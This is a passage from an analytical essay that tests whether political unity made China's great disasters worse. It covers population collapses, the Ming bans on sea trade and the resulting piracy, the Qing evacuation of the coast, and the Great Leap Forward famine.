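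The tax figures also cover only the eighteenth century. In 1755 the Qing conquered the Zunghar khanate, the last major nomadic empire in Asia, and their military spending then fell in real terms for decades. Low taxes in 1780 are therefore weak evidence of how earlier emperors balanced taxes against defense when the steppe nomads were still a threat.

### The largest losses

Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than five million people, compared with two in Europe, including the Thirty Years War. They call all such figures "highly speculative" and note that most of the victims died of disease and hunger. Using a fixed threshold also makes China look worse, because China usually had more people than Europe.

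Estimates of the fall in total population are more useful for judging severity. Ko and colleagues quote the historian Dieter Kuhn as writing that China lost roughly 30 million people, "or one third of the population", between 1223 and 1292, which left 75 million. A fall from 105 million to 75 million is about 29 percent. The population may have fallen by up to another quarter when the Mongols' Yuan dynasty ended in the following century. For An Lushan's revolt against the Tang and the change from Ming to Qing, the best-known figures are death tolls by Matthew White, whose compendium Ko and colleagues use for war deaths.

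| Episode | Estimated loss | How it began | China unified beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of the Han, second and third centuries | More than half the population | Revolts, then war among generals | Yes |
| An Lushan's revolt, 755–763 | About 13 million deaths | A frontier general rebelled | Yes |
| Mongol conquest, 1223–1292 | About 30 million people | Invasion | No |
| Fall of the Yuan, fourteenth century | Up to a quarter of the population | Revolts, amid floods and epidemics | Yes |
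| Fall of the Ming and Qing conquest, seventeenth century | About 25 million deaths | Revolts, then invasion | Yes |

After the fall of Rome, Europe as a whole had only one comparable collapse, the Black Death of the fourteenth century, which killed perhaps a third to a half of its people. That loss was at least as severe as the one China suffered in the Mongol conquest. The two regions therefore differ less in the size of their worst loss than in how many large losses they had. This record fits poorly with the claim that unity brings fewer but larger disasters, since China had more of the large ones. If we exclude the Black Death, which borders could not stop, Europe had no collapse comparable to the five Chinese episodes.

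China's population recovered from all of these losses and exceeded 300 million by 1800. Ko and colleagues suspect that the damage to knowledge lasted longer. Before modern record-keeping, most technical skill existed only in people's heads. It grew slowly as the population grew and disappeared quickly when many people died, so repeated crises may have interrupted Chinese invention just as it was speeding up. They do not test this conjecture.

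### How good the figures are

Ko and colleagues base their main test of variability on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). They see no difference between China and Europe in how much population varied before 400, when empires ruled both, or between 400 and 600, when both were divided. A difference appears only after about 600, when China reunited and Europe did not. They also fitted a simple curve with one bend to each series, which accounts for about 94 percent of the variation in Europe's population and 78 percent in China's.

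The theory requires that timing, but the evidence for it is thin. Each series has 14 points, at intervals of 50, 100 or 200 years, so the two centuries of shared division contain at most a few observations. The *Atlas* also seems to omit a collapse in China's population. Ko and colleagues' other source, the historian Cao Shuji, puts that population at 23 million in the late third century, less than half the number Han officials had recorded. If China's population varied no more than Europe's before 400, then either the Roman world suffered a similar collapse or McEvedy and Jones smoothed out the Chinese one.

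McEvedy and Jones smoothed their population figures a good deal. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined their methods and found that many of their figures for years before 1500 are little more than guesses. They believed that early populations grew at a steady rate and preferred estimates that fitted such a curve. They gave 35 percent of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000, and their figures for Austria rise by 250,000 people in every half-century from 1650 to 1800. They also supplied figures for Germany before the late Middle Ages, although they admitted that there were almost no data for that period.

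Ko and colleagues argue that the smoothing biases the data against their finding, because the *Atlas* omits or understates several sharp declines in China. Their argument would hold if McEvedy and Jones had smoothed both regions equally, but Chinese dynasties counted their taxpayers, while nobody counted the early medieval Germans. If McEvedy and Jones drew steady curves wherever they had no records, they smoothed Europe more, and part of the measured difference in variability comes from differences in record-keeping. Guinnane also reports a complaint by the economic historian Kent Deng that they ignored usable Chinese sources, which may have made their Chinese figures too smooth as well. We can't determine from the *Atlas* alone which bias is larger.

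Cao's estimates are more frequent and probably more accurate. They show population drops at the end of the Xin, Han, Sui, Yuan and Ming dynasties, and during An Lushan's revolt and the Jurchen and Mongol invasions. But they cover only China, so they can't show that Europe was steadier.

Chinese official registers exaggerate population collapses, the opposite fault from the *Atlas*. After the Han fell, the registered population dropped from more than 50 million to 7 million. If Cao's figure of 23 million is right, about a third of the apparent loss was people whom officials had failed to count. Tang officials likewise registered about 53 million people in 755, the year An Lushan rebelled, and about 17 million in 764. Many of the missing 36 million were alive but had fled their homes or lived in provinces that no longer reported to the court, though some writers have counted them all as dead.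 White's estimate of 13 million deaths is about a third of the drop in the registers, but it would still be a quarter of the people registered in 755.

### When China was divided

Even with perfect figures, China and Europe would be a sample of only two. They differed in crops, climate, religion and neighbors as well as in their number of governments, and any of these differences could have made one population less stable than the other. In *Why Didn't China Give Birth to Democracy?*, from The Scholar's Stage, Tanner Greer names three other systems of rival states: China before 221 BC, Japan during its civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and India after the Mughal empire broke up. He uses them to dispute a theory about the origins of parliaments, but they would also be good cases for testing whether division limits losses.

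China's divided periods can also be compared with its unified ones, since language, farming and neighbors were much the same in both. *States and Wars* (Ma and Chen, 2020) lists 2,471 wars fought in and around China between 221 BC and 1911. Of these, 990 were between farming states and nomadic ones, 789 were between farming states, and 692 were rebellions. It dates the long periods of disunity to 220–581 and to the centuries between the fall of the Tang in 907 and the Mongol conquest.

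In unified periods, rebellions broke out about once every three years on average. The rate was far higher in some decades, with more than six a year in the 620s, after the Sui dynasty had fallen, and about five a year in the 1260s, 1550s and 1850s. This only roughly fits a picture of long calm and sudden violence under unity, since the Ming dynasty lasted almost a century after the surge of the 1550s. The sources also omit the size and length of each war, so a local rising counts as much as a war that killed millions.

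Ma and Chen's dates create a bigger problem for the argument, because they place most of the Mongol conquest in a period of disunity. In 1223, three main states shared China: the Western Xia in the northwest, the Jin in the north and the Song in the south. The Mongols destroyed the Western Xia in 1227, the Jin in 1234 and the Song in 1279. China was therefore divided for 56 of the 69 years in which it lost nearly a third of its people. Division may have slowed the Mongols, but it did not keep the losses small, and the Song even helped them destroy the Jin. Ma and Chen also object that Ko and colleagues, by describing a threat from one direction, leave out such periods, when Chinese states had enemies on several sides, much as European states did.

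The Mongol case is one of the largest losses on the list, but it is poor evidence for the dangers of unity. It does not show that division made things worse either, because an invader of that strength might have done just as much harm to a united China.

Unity did not make war rare in China. Dincecco and Wang map 1,468 land conflicts in China and 856 in Europe between 1000 and 1799. The totals come from different reference works, so the gap may mean little, but they are not evidence that China had fewer wars. Dincecco and Wang also cite the economic historian Philip Hoffman, who found that early modern China fought interstate wars in 56 percent of years, England in 53 percent and France in 52 percent.

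China and Europe fought different kinds of wars. More than 65 percent of the Chinese conflicts were rebellions and civil wars, and over 80 percent of China's foreign conflicts were against nomads. The vast majority of European conflicts were between rival states. A successful rebellion in China could bring down the country's only government, while a war between two European kings usually left both of their governments, and those of their neighbors, in place.

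### Collapse and command

Most of the deaths in the table's five episodes came from invaders, rebel armies, hunger and disease, often after the government had lost control. None of the episodes was a centrally imposed disaster. They could look the same whether Chinese emperors gave ten times as many murderous orders as European kings or a tenth as many.

An Lushan's revolt comes closest to being an exception. Emperor Xuanzong, who ruled from 712 to 756, wanted his frontier armies to respond faster, so he gave their governors much of the central government's authority. An Lushan, his favorite, was the most powerful governor. His army was so strong that people suspected him of planning to seize power, and Ko and colleagues think this suspicion helped drive him to revolt. Imperial policy therefore did contribute to the disaster, by giving power away. The early Ming dynasty had a similar problem.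 The emperor lived in the south while his uncle, the Prince of Yan, ran the defense of the north. They went to war in 1399, and the uncle won, took the throne and moved the capital to Beijing, where he could control the northern army himself.

Emperors could keep their best troops close and leave distant frontiers exposed, or give strong armies to distant generals and risk civil war. Both dangers came from their limited control over a large territory. The Great Leap Forward was a different kind of disaster, because Mao's government had far more control.

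No emperor's order appears among the causes of China's great population losses. Premodern emperors were probably too weak to starve a third of their subjects by decree, but the figures are too coarse to rule out smaller disasters caused by their orders. If an order killed 3 percent of the population and births made up the loss within a generation, a series with one figure per century would not show it.

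Whether collapse should count against unity depends on what we want to compare. It clearly should if we are comparing overall safety, because when one government organizes defense and famine relief for a whole civilization, its fall leaves no neighboring government able to take over. Dincecco and Wang add that centralization can make revolts larger by increasing the scale on which people organize against the government.

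The years of peace before a collapse also count. Suppose a dynasty keeps the peace for 250 years and a quarter of the population dies when it falls. That is equivalent to losing about 1.1 percent of the population every decade. Rival states would save lives overall only if their own wars, revolts and failed defenses killed a smaller share of the population over the same 250 years. They would also have had to face the same nomads, and in Ko and colleagues' model a severe threat from one side bankrupts the small frontier state first. So only part of the death toll from a dynasty's fall, and perhaps none of it, is due to unity. The other deaths would have happened anyway, at other times and under other governments.

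## The Ming bans on sea trade

We can find out what harm a single imperial order did only if we know what the court ordered. The most famous case is the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), which sent huge fleets across the Indian Ocean, later abandoned them, and banned its subjects from trading overseas for two centuries.

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Jared Diamond attributes the end of the fleets to a power struggle at court. The palace eunuchs ran the voyages. When their opponents won the struggle, they stopped the voyages, dismantled the shipyards and banned ocean-going shipping. Diamond thinks the decision became irreversible because China had no shipyards left to build ships that would show it was a mistake.

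This account merges two policies. The court's fleets sailed between 1405 and 1433. The ban on private voyages began 34 years before the first fleet left and lasted more than 130 years after the last one returned.

| Period | The court's own fleets | Private overseas trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1371–1402 | None of any size | Illegal |
| 1403–1435 | Seven expeditions | Illegal, which protects the court's own trade |
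| 1435–1547 | None | Illegal, but many local officials tolerate it or take part |
| 1548–1567 | None | Illegal, with harsh enforcement |
| 1567–1644 | None | Legal with a license, except with Japan |

### The ban on private voyages

Earlier dynasties had mostly welcomed sea trade. Overseas commerce was legal under the Song (960–1279) and the Mongols' Yuan dynasty (1279–1368). According to *Introduction: China and the East Asia Maritime Region*, the port of Quanzhou in Fujian was so cosmopolitan that some of its surviving gravestones are in Arabic, Persian, Syriac and Latin.

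At the end of 1371, the first Ming emperor, Hongwu, told his commander in Zhejiang to "continue prohibiting" coastal residents from going to sea privately. This is the earliest such order on record, according to Siu (2022), *Maritime Exclusion Policy in Ming China and Chosŏn Korea, 1368-1450*, though its wording implies that there had been an earlier one. Siu counts at least 61 orders that reaffirmed or clarified the ban before 1567, or about one every three years.

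The ban covered private voyages on the high seas and private dealings with foreigners, and the legal code prohibited exports of horses, weapons, coins, cloth and silk. In 1394 the court forbade people to sell or use foreign goods, and in 1404 it forbade them to own or build seagoing ships. But the ban never closed the coast completely. The code allowed shipping along the coast, and people could fish in coastal waters except between 1384 and 1437. Foreign goods could still enter legally with tribute missions, in which foreign governments exchanged gifts with the emperor and also did some trade.

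Hongwu had several reasons for the ban. Pirates from Japan were raiding the coast and carrying people off as slaves, supporters of two coastal warlords he had defeated were still a danger, and he distrusted merchants and foreigners. Siu adds that the court wanted the profits of foreign trade for itself and hoped to keep firearm technology and precious metals in the country. On this reading, the ban was partly a way to protect a state monopoly, not simply an act of hostility to trade.

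### Why the fleets stopped

Yongle, the former Prince of Yan who won the civil war of 1399–1402, kept the ban and sent out fleets under the eunuch admiral Zheng He. *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans* (2014) counts seven expeditions, which went as far as the Persian Gulf and East Africa. A typical expedition had more than 300 vessels and over 28,000 people.

Historians usually explain the end of the voyages by their cost, the Mongol threat in the north or the officials' Confucian dislike of commerce. Siu emphasizes a struggle over who controlled the empire's money. Under Hongwu, eunuchs held the keys to the palace treasuries and officials kept the accounts. The two groups cooperated well enough because Hongwu was frugal. Yongle spent heavily, building a new capital at Beijing, rebuilding the Grand Canal, leading five campaigns against the Mongols and annexing Annam, in what is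 now northern Vietnam.

Yongle also gave his eunuch commanders edicts that let them draw money and goods for the voyages directly from the treasuries. What they brought home went into storehouses that eunuchs controlled. The officials therefore had to pay for the voyages but received almost none of the income. They printed money, raised levies and diverted funds from disaster relief, roads and irrigation. A voyage could thus drain the government's budget even if it enriched the emperor. The gross profit on pepper may have been 700 percent or more, although many historians assume that the voyages lost money.

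The voyages stopped when officials gained power relative to the emperor and resumed when they lost it. In 1421 lightning set fire to three new palace halls in Beijing. The emperor, Yongle, took this as a warning from Heaven and asked for criticism, and his officials attacked the voyages. He suspended them, imprisoned some of his critics, and ordered a new voyage in 1424, a few months before he died. His son, who owed the throne to the officials' support, canceled the voyages immediately. The next emperor, Xuande, revived them in 1430, just after the death of the minister who had run the empire's finances for three decades and had consistently opposed the voyages.

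When Xuande died in 1435, his heir was eight years old and the officials governed for him. They abolished naval posts, demolished seagoing ships or converted them into boats that couldn't sail in deep water, and stopped most production of export goods. In 1436 they converted 15 percent of the grain tax to silver and set it aside as the emperor's own fund, which kept him away from the rest of the public revenue.

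The young emperor still ordered a new seagoing ship for a mission from Bengal in 1439 and another for Javanese envoys in 1447, and he sent missions to Southeast Asia. The Mongols captured him in battle in 1449, and the officials restored the restrictions under his successor. When a later emperor asked about the old voyages, senior officials ordered the records destroyed.

The ships of 1439 and 1447 are evidence against Diamond's claim that the decision was irreversible because no shipyards remained. The court could still build seagoing ships, but its officials refused to pay for a fleet. China did eventually lose its largest vessels, and a Macmillan history textbook dates the breaking up of the last ships with three or more masts to after 1474.

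Siu's explanation fits the sequence of stops and starts well, but it doesn't rule out the older explanations. The Mongol victory of 1449 would have drawn money to the northern frontier whoever controlled the treasury. Scholar-officials also compiled the main court records, and they had good reason to describe the eunuchs' voyages as wasteful.

In *How to Get Rich*, Diamond says one despot could halt innovation in China. But in 1435 the emperor was a child, and three of the four emperors who reigned between 1402 and 1449 wanted the ships to sail. The officials who stopped the voyages acted as an internal check on an expensive imperial project. Such checks can block good projects as well as bad ones, as in Sah's hierarchy, where a project needs every reviewer's approval. If ending the voyages was a mistake, it is a poor example of one made because nobody could refuse the emperor.

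### How private trade returned

The end of the fleets, if anything, opened the sea to private merchants, although popular accounts treat it as the moment when China turned away from the sea. While the court ran its own fleets, it had a monopoly to protect. Permission to fish mattered because fishing boats gave good cover for trade with foreigners. In 1431 Zhejiang asked permission for its people to fish in coastal waters, and Xuande, who was preparing the last great voyage, refused. In 1437, with the fleets gone, the court approved the same request from the region around Nanjing.

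Local officials often took part in this trade. Most of the smuggling cases the court punished between 1368 and 1529 involved local officials or military officers. Ch'oe Pu, a Korean shipwrecked in China in 1488, found that merchants in the southeastern ports regularly sailed overseas and openly sold foreign goods.

Officials also worked to change the law. Coastal shipping became legal in Fujian in 1452 and in Zhejiang in 1472. Between the 1490s and the 1510s, officials in Guangdong persuaded the court to admit more foreign merchants, and from 1509 they charged a 20 percent duty on incoming cargo. These changes are better evidence of growing trade than the number of smuggling cases, which could also rise if policing became stricter.

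The historian Lin Renchuan thought the strict ban itself drove merchants into private trade. Siu's research points instead to the gap the state fleets left and to the coastal officials who let merchants fill it. The two explanations may apply to different periods, since enforcement was loose in the late fifteenth century and harsh in the mid-sixteenth.

Under the looser approach, officials tolerated private trade but wrote no rules for it, so merchants had to protect their own cargoes and settle their own disputes. Some formed armed gangs. In late 1449 the rebel Huang Xiaoyang attacked the coast with more than 300 ships and besieged Guangzhou for months. The court, which was at war with the Mongols and wanted peace on the coast, reissued the ban in 1449, 1459 and 1460. The bans left the provinces with a trade that was too profitable to stop and had no legal protection.

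### From smuggling to piracy

By the 1540s, more than 130 Chinese merchant groups were trading from islands off the coast. The busiest base was Shuangyu, near Ningbo, where they exchanged silk and porcelain for weapons and Japanese silver. Japan had discovered large silver deposits in the 1530s, but the court had barred the Japanese from China after rival Japanese trade missions fought in Ningbo in 1523. Silk was very profitable abroad. In the 1580s, raw silk that cost 100 ounces of silver in the lower Yangzi region sold for 500 in the Philippines.

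In 1548 and 1549, Ming forces destroyed more than 1,200 illegal boats and killed hundreds of smugglers. The court then tightened enforcement by organizing coastal households into groups of ten and making all ten households liable to execution if a member of one traded illegally. Coastal forces also stopped merchants from landing.

These merchants had ships, weapons and foreign customers, but they could no longer buy silk, so many began to steal it. More than 80 percent of the pirates were Chinese, although contemporaries called them *wokou*, or Japanese bandits. Their most powerful leader, Wang Zhi, operated from Japan and promised that the raids would end if the government reopened the ports of Zhejiang. A governor of Fujian also blamed the ban, writing that "when the market is closed merchants become pirates".

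Kung and Ma (2014), in *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, tested this explanation using yearly counts of pirate attacks from 1371 to 1640 in all 33 coastal prefectures, the administrative units below the province. They took the counts from the *Veritable Records*, the court's official chronicle. The whole coast had about one attack a year for nearly two centuries, then more than thirty a year between 1550 and 1567.

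If merchants turned to piracy because they had lost access to trade goods, attacks should have risen most in the places that produced those goods. Kung and Ma therefore compared 11 prefectures that had an imperial silk bureau, a sign of a major silk industry, with the 22 that didn't. Their method, called difference-in-differences, measures

(change in attacks in silk prefectures) − (change in attacks in other prefectures)

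The subtraction removes anything that affected the whole coast equally, such as a weak emperor or a general rise in demand for Chinese goods. It also removes permanent differences between prefectures, such as a convenient harbor.

After 1550, the number of attacks per year rose by about 1.3 more in each silk prefecture than in others, with a margin of error of about 0.7. The gap closed after 1567. Kung and Ma describe the rise as 1.3 times greater, but their estimate is a difference in the number of attacks, not a ratio. If there were thirty attacks a year on the whole coast, the estimate implies about 1.8 a year in each silk prefecture and 0.5 in each of the others.

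The timing supports their explanation, since silk prefectures did not suffer noticeably more attacks than others before 1551. Kung and Ma found a similar result when they studied only the years 1522 to 1572, used old trading ports or urbanization in place of silk, or took their data on attacks from a separate compilation based largely on local histories. The result also held after they adjusted for famine, population density, naval garrisons, European shipping and Japan's civil wars.

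Silk prefectures may have attracted pirates simply because they were rich, so Kung and Ma used the amount of loamy soil to help predict where silk was produced. Silkworms eat mulberry leaves, which spoil quickly, so producers needed mulberry trees nearby, and these grow best in loamy soil. Nobody could have changed the soil in response to piracy. Using only the differences in silk production predicted by soil, Kung and Ma found an even larger effect, of 2.6 to 3.1 extra attacks a year. They allowed for the fact that loamy soil also grows grain, but other differences between regions could still affect the estimate. If the loamy prefectures were also easier to reach from Japan, for example, the estimate would partly reflect that.

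The comparison shows that pirate attacks rose more on the silk coast than elsewhere when enforcement was harshest. It doesn't show how many of the attacks elsewhere were due to enforcement, because it subtracts any rise common to both groups. It also can't fully separate the effect of enforcement from that of other events on the silk coast in the same years. The fall in attacks after 1567 is particularly hard to interpret. Ming generals such as Qi Jiguang had defeated some of the largest pirate bands by the mid-1560s, so legal trade probably explains only part of the fall.

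Murakami (2017), in *The rise and fall of the Chinese pirates*, names two main causes of the piracy: the ban and a shortage of money in China despite Japan's large output of silver. The two reinforced each other, since the ban kept Chinese merchants from legally selling goods to Japan for silver. The written ban can't have caused the surge alone, because it had existed since 1371. By around 1550, however, a large illegal trade had grown up, and the government began seriously trying to stop it.

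Enforcement was uneven even during this crackdown. Officials in Guangdong saw smuggled silver flowing into neighboring Fujian and wanted a share. By 1554 one of them, Wang Bo, had agreed to let Portuguese merchants trade at Guangzhou for a 20 percent duty and 500 ounces of silver a year. The court had banned the Portuguese, so he advised them to pose as envoys from Siam. They settled at Macao in 1557, and administrators outside the Guangzhou government did not realize what was happening there until the 1560s. Competition between the two provinces had opened a way around the ban, much as competition between states might have.

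In 1567 a new emperor, Longqing, took the throne, and the court began to license private voyages to every country except Japan. Many historians see this as a surrender to demands from the coast. Lim, in *From Haijin to Kaihai*, argues instead that it completed a gradual change of policy under the previous emperor, Jiajing. If Lim is right, the court had been learning from the failure of the bans before Longqing took the throne.

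### The Qing evacuation of the coast

The Qing dynasty, which took Beijing in 1644, later used a much harsher method against a more dangerous enemy, Zheng Chenggong, known in Europe as Koxinga. He was the son of a pirate turned Ming official. He fought on for the fallen dynasty with a large fleet, and in 1662 he captured Taiwan from the Dutch. His forces depended on food, timber, recruits and trade goods from the mainland. The Qing had no navy that could defeat him, so in 1661 they ordered the people of the southeastern coast to move inland.

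Soldiers marked out a boundary, often 15 to 25 kilometers from the sea. They burned houses and boats on the seaward side and killed people who went back. Fujian and Guangdong suffered most, but the evacuation also reached Zhejiang and was enforced less strictly in provinces farther north. The government gave evacuees little land or food.

The number of people displaced is not reliably known, but given the length of the coast, it was at least in the hundreds of thousands and may have been in the millions. In what is now Hong Kong, about 16,000 people are said to have left and only 1,648 to have returned when the rules eased. Qu Dajun, a Guangdong writer who lived through the evacuation, wrote that hundreds of thousands died in his province. He had no census and was loyal to the Ming, so his figure gives at most a rough idea of the scale. In 1673 the governor-general of Fujian reported that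 his province had lost more than 20,000 *qing* of farmland, or over 120,000 hectares.

The evacuation did not defeat the Zheng family, who held Taiwan for another two decades. The traveler Yu Yonghe wrote at the end of the century that merchants had bribed the coastal guards and sent their goods to the Zhengs, who sold them abroad. Because the Qing had driven honest merchants from the sea, the Zhengs gained a near monopoly of China's overseas trade.

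Officials inside the empire won some relief. As he was dying, Guangdong's governor wrote a memorial begging the court to let people go home, and in 1669 the court allowed many of them to return. But in Fujian the Qing enforced the boundary again in the late 1670s, after Zheng forces returned to the mainland. The evacuation ended only after a Qing fleet forced Taiwan to surrender in 1683. The court legalized private overseas trade the following year.

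This was a centrally imposed disaster, since most of the victims suffered because their own government drove them from their homes. But the government gave the order during a war with a rival Chinese regime, and let people return once that regime was gone. A united China at peace would have had no reason to empty its own coast, so the case shows both what a powerful government could do to its subjects and how competition between governments can provoke such orders.

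### What the bans cost

The Ming court made a long series of decisions about seafaring, not the single decision Diamond describes. It halted the state voyages three times between 1421 and 1435 and restarted them twice. It also issued dozens of orders about private trade, relaxed some of the rules, tightened them again and finally legalized most of the trade. As Diamond says, an order from Beijing legally bound every port in the country, but for most of the period its effect depended on officials who had good reasons to ignore it.

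The deaths are hard to estimate. Pirates raided more than two-thirds of the coastal prefectures between 1550 and 1567 and occupied a third of them. Nearly 80 percent of the counties in coastal Jiangsu and Zhejiang, 77 in all, reportedly built walls. Pirates also sold captives abroad. In 1556 a Chinese envoy found two or three hundred Chinese slaves in one part of southern Japan.

The death toll was still small relative to China's population. One attack in 1372 killed about 350 people. If every attack between 1550 and 1567 had been as deadly, about 190,000 people would have died, or less than 0.2 percent of a population of well over 100 million. This estimate is probably too high for the raids themselves, because many involved fewer than a hundred pirates, but it excludes deaths from hunger and from fighting between armies. Even half a million deaths in the Qing evacuation would have been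 no more than about 0.5 percent of the population. Both losses were terrible for the coast, but they were far smaller than those that followed the fall of dynasties.

The larger charge against the bans is that they set China back for centuries. Kung and Ma see the piracy crisis as an early sign of the conflict that ended in the Opium War of 1839–1842, when Britain forced China to open more ports. *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay* (2019) argues that the Ming neglected maritime problems because they were preoccupied with the northern frontier, with serious consequences for China's future at sea. A merchant who had to bribe officials and hide his ships could not build a large lawful company, and he could expect no help from his government against armed European rivals. Some prosperous coastal towns reportedly never recovered from the pirate attacks, although Kung and Ma did not test for lasting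 effects.

Other historians emphasize how much trade continued despite the bans. The Macmillan textbook describes a government that stopped promoting trade and left it to private merchants and migrants, who continued to sail to the South China Sea and the Indian Ocean. After 1567 the legal trade grew quickly. In the 1580s, Chinese silk provided over 90 percent of customs revenue at Manila, the main Asian port for trade with the Americas. Siu thinks the story of Chinese isolation appeals to modern readers partly because it offers a simple explanation for China's later weakness.

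The dates support this second group's view. After the Ming ban ended in 1567, private overseas trade was legal, though with many restrictions, for more than 200 of the 272 years before the Opium War, so Chinese merchants had time to recover. If government policy caused China's weakness at sea in 1839, the lack of a strong ocean-going navy is a more likely cause than the Ming ban on private trade.

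The end of the state fleets probably harmed China less than Diamond suggests. The fleets followed established routes to known ports, so there is little reason to think another ten voyages would have reached America. He is right that a Chinese captain with a plan like Columbus's would have had no second government at home to ask for money. But nobody knows whether such a captain existed, and we can't estimate the value of a voyage that nobody proposed. We also can't say how much larger Ming trade would have been without the ban, because smuggling left no customs records.

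The policies took different lengths of time to correct. The ban on private trade lasted 196 years, but its most violent phase was about 19. The Qing evacuation lasted 8 years in much of Guangdong and about 22 in the worst-affected parts of the coast. Nobody revived the state fleets. In each case, most of the pressure for change came from the empire's own officials and merchants, who could see the damage but could not overrule the court.

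Neighboring states helped less than the theory of rivalry predicts. Japanese lords sheltered Wang Zhi and gave Chinese merchants a place to live and trade, a clear case of exit. But some of those merchants had no legal way to trade at home and returned as raiders, so exit made the violence worse. Korea offered little example of a different policy because its government also restricted private voyages. Its new Chosŏn dynasty adopted the Ming legal code in 1392 and later required permits for sailing, although Siu finds that it never banned private sea trade as completely as the Ming did. In the 1630s Japan also forbade its people to go abroad. Three of East Asia's independent governments therefore restricted their subjects' voyages, a case of correlated error.

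Unity also doesn't explain why the Ming adopted the ban. The Yuan had ruled the same coast as part of a unified empire and allowed private merchants to trade overseas for most of that time. Unity let a bad policy apply to every Chinese port at once, but the policy came from Hongwu's fears and the court's wish for revenue. The ban's effects were limited because the Ming government was too weak to enforce it for long. A unified government with agents in every village would have been much harder to evade.

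## The Great Leap Forward famine

By the late 1950s the Communist Party had officials in every village who controlled what people planted, stored and ate, which the Ming emperors had never had. In 1958 Mao used that control to launch the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize within a few years while also raising farm output. Harvests fell instead, and the state took a larger share of them. From 1959 to 1961 the famine killed an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*), more than any other famine in history.

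### From Moscow to Lushan

Rivalry between states helped to start the campaign. In November 1957, after Nikita Khrushchev had said that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in fifteen years, Mao declared in Moscow that China would overtake Britain in the same time. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, had long resisted such timetables. In early 1958 Mao attacked them at a series of party conferences until both confessed to excessive caution. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) treats this as the point after which every party member had to follow Mao closely or expect punishment. In the terms of Sah's model, the project now needed only one reviewer's approval.

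About 41 million agricultural workers, a fifth of the total, stopped farming between 1957 and 1958. Some 17 million of them went into iron, steel and other heavy industry in the countryside, and 16 million moved to the cities. The government also raised investment from 24.9 percent of national income in 1957 to 43.8 percent in 1959 (An, Li and Yang 2001, *China's Great Leap*) and put most of it into heavy industry. Meanwhile officials merged the collective farms into much larger people's communes. Villagers ate in communal kitchens, earned no wages and could not legally keep grain at home.

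Local officials competed to report miraculous harvests, which people called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. On June 8, 1958, a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tons per hectare, which would be exceptional even on a modern farm. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming 450 tons of rice per hectare. Fan and colleagues have figures for 22 provinces, all of which exaggerated their 1958 harvest. Jilin overstated its output by 13 percent, Sichuan by 100 percent and Shandong by 308 percent.

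The leaders in Beijing knew that some of this was false, but they didn't discount it nearly enough. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier for agriculture, allowed for exaggeration and still forecast a harvest of 425 million tons, with at least 375 million guaranteed. The true figure was about 200 million. Mao worried about what to do with the expected surplus and proposed planting less grain. The sown area fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959.

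Party leaders had one good chance to change course in July 1959, when they met at Lushan, a mountain resort. The defense minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a letter there criticizing the Leap and the false reports. Meng and colleagues describe Peng as the only senior leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, although Fan and colleagues point out that his letter doesn't mention one. Mao purged Peng. The state collected most of its grain in October and November, so there was still time to lower the quotas before the most important harvest. Instead, officials who had seen what happened to Peng kept reporting high output.

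The worst months were the following winter and spring. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders hid the deaths, stopped refugees from leaving and persecuted peasants who resisted the quotas. China exported 4.16 million tons of grain in 1959, its highest net figure of the 1950s and 1960s, and about 2.7 million in 1960. The 1959 exports would have fed 25 million people for a year at 165 kilograms each, the official minimum ration for an urban adult who did little physical work.

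### Counting the dead

The lowest estimate of the death toll in common use is 16.5 million, by the demographer Ansley Coale. The demographer Judith Banister estimated 30 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter estimated 45 million. China had about 650 million people, so these estimates range from roughly 2.5 to 7 percent of the population. The Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward* uses a figure of one in twenty, which is within that range.

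These are all estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond those expected in ordinary years. Facts and Details' *Great Famine of Maoist-Era China* quotes the journalist Chris Buckley, who attributes the spread partly to different assumptions about the normal death rate and partly to uncertainty over how many deaths the official statistics missed. The assumed normal rate has a limited effect, since changing it by one death per thousand people changes the three-year total by about 2 million.

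Missing records can matter much more. Suppose officials report 25 deaths per thousand in a famine year and the normal rate is 11, so the excess is 14. If they failed to record a fifth of that year's deaths, the true rate was about 31 and the excess was about 20, almost 50% higher. Dikötter used local party archives to argue that the published statistics omitted a great many deaths. Fan and colleagues compare death rates in the famine with those of 1955–1957 and estimate about 17 million excess deaths, near the bottom of the range of estimates.

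Even the highest estimate of the famine's death toll is a smaller share of the population than China lost when the Han or Yuan dynasty collapsed. But in 1960 the government was at peace, in full control of the country and still collecting its grain quotas, which makes the famine the clearest large example of a centrally imposed disaster.

### Why the harvest fell

The party blamed the weather and called the period "three years of natural calamities". The weather was bad, but similar weather in earlier years had not caused such large losses. Economists have therefore tried to divide the fall in output among several causes.

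*The Great Leap Forward* (Li and Yang, 2005) attributes 61 percent of the fall in grain output to two policies, the diversion of resources from farming to industry and the excessive collection of grain. Although the state collected grain after the harvest, taking too much reduced the next harvest because underfed peasants did less work in the spring. By 1960 villagers had also eaten some of the seed and were eating unripe crops from the fields.

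The method is to estimate how provincial output depends on labor, land, weather, fertilizer and other inputs, including how much food the workers had, and then calculate how much output each change would have removed. In the 2001 version, An and colleagues attributed 52 percent of the fall to over-collection and 29 percent to the diversion of resources, about 80 percent in total. They attributed another 17.5 percent to waste and disruption from communal dining and 16 percent to weather, while greater use of modern inputs offset part of the loss. The drop in the combined share from 80 to 61 percent between two versions of the study suggests that the exact shares are unreliable. In both versions, though, these two policies caused most of the decline.

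### Enough food, in the wrong places

Meng and colleagues argue that a poor harvest and heavy quotas don't explain the famine by themselves, because the countryside as a whole still had enough to eat. They compare the grain left in rural areas after the state took its share with two estimates of what people needed. The first is an average of 1,871 calories per person per day, enough for heavy work and healthy children. The second, their estimate of the minimum needed to stay alive, is 804. The 1959 harvest left villagers with an average of 2,329.

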